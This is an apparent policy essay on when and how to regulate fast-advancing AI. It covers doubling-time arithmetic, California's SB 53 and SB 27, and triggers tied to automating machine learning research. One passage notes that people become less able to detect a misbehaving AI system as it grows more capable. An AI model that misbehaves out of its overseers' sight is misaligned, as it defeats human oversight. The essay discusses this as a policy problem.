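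Early work can also address the wrong problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that people in 1925 could not have foreseen many of the challenges of the next hundred years. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a general "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may entrench policies that don't work, while late ones leave society exposed. SB 53 is partly an attempt to gather evidence first, by having companies disclose how they manage risks and letting officials check. That is sensible if the warning time is long enough to gather the evidence and act on it. When it might not be, general preparations such as training officials and rehearsing shutdowns are a safer choice than detailed rules for a particular technology.

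In the energy example, a limit on how much land solar panels may cover would have to be set early. If the area they cover doubled every year, panels would cover a tenth of all land within five years, and their owners would have the money and influence to resist a limit. Better methods of recycling the panels could wait, because engineers with more capable AI would soon improve on anything designed today.

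### Slowing the trend

When a threshold is many doublings away, lengthening the doubling time gains the most time. If energy use doubled every two years instead of every year, the world would reach 6,000 TW in 16.6 years instead of 8.3. Raising the threshold tenfold while energy use still doubled every year would add only 3.3 years.

SB 27, which is designed to slow AI development, would cap the percentage of a developer's computing power that may go to advanced AI research and make developers wait before using a new model to automate that research. A cap that halved a developer's research computing would set the developer back one doubling, or about half a year at the long-run growth rate of training computation. After that, its research computing could grow as fast as before unless the state lowered the percentage.

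The waiting period could matter more if AI research accelerates. Suppose the first new generation of models takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the last. Ten generations would take 24 months. A three-month wait after each would raise the total to 54 months, and no later generation could take less than three months. The wait would slow developers much less if they could make nearly as much progress with their older models.

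Lifland and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's sponsors, support SB 27 because they think it could meaningfully slow AI development and leave more time for safety research. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) also supports the bill, because recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. Mowshowitz would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier, fearing that officials would apply it badly or too aggressively, and still expects good objections to its main provisions.

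A slowdown in one place may just help competitors elsewhere. MacAskill and Moorhouse think regulation to slow development would probably need international agreement to be effective. They suggest that a country with a large lead could slow down during the most dangerous period without losing it, but the race to build that lead would speed up development. They also suggest making some software advances earlier, so that fewer remain to be made all at once later. This would use up some warning time now for an uncertain gain.

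### Acting on agreed early signs

Governments could instead agree in advance to act when a particular sign appears. With yearly doublings and a five-year response lag, a limit of 6,000 TW would require action at 188 TW, when solar panels covered only about 3% of the land. Many people would then consider a limit premature, which is why agreeing in advance would help.

MacAskill and Moorhouse propose that the trigger for AI be the point at which it has automated half of machine learning researchers' work. A clear line would prevent a new argument over every modest advance. This trigger could also come early enough to be useful. If the other half of the work still needed people, research could go at most about twice as fast, so most of the acceleration would still lie ahead.

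However, the time between half and full automation might be short. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that some people expect recursive self-improvement by the summer of 2027, but that it is premature to give up on policy. Also, most of the evidence about automated research comes from the companies that a trigger would restrict, and they could dispute how to measure "half of the work". Independent auditors with access to company records would make the trigger more credible.

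An early trigger will sometimes cause a false alarm and hold up useful work. Temporary measures, such as extra tests or a pause of a few weeks, would limit the delay. They would also give officials practice before they had to use stronger powers.

### Using AI to shorten the response

AI could shorten the response lag by doing safety research, drafting rules and checking compliance. MacAskill and Moorhouse think getting this help even a few months earlier could be very valuable during a period of rapid change. Software makers have already issued record numbers of security fixes, probably with AI's help. But security fixes have fairly clear tests of success, and it is much harder to check whether a safety method will work on a more capable model or whether a new regulation is wise.

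Safety research also gets harder as AI systems become more capable, because people are less able to notice when a system is misbehaving. Researchers would then be relying on a system's work to decide whether they could trust it.

Governments are also slow to adopt AI. In 2025, American and British civil servants working on sensitive matters could not easily use the best models available to the public. New procurement rules and secure versions of the models could fix that fairly soon. It would be harder to persuade ministers to take good advice from AI when they dislike it, since they can already ignore good advice from people.

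Even excellent AI would shorten only part of the lag. Suppose a 20-year response consists of eight years of research and drafting and 12 years of negotiation, ratification and construction. If AI made the research and drafting ten times as fast but didn't speed up the rest, the response would still take 12.8 years. With yearly doublings, the world would reach 6,000 TW four and a half years before the response was finished.
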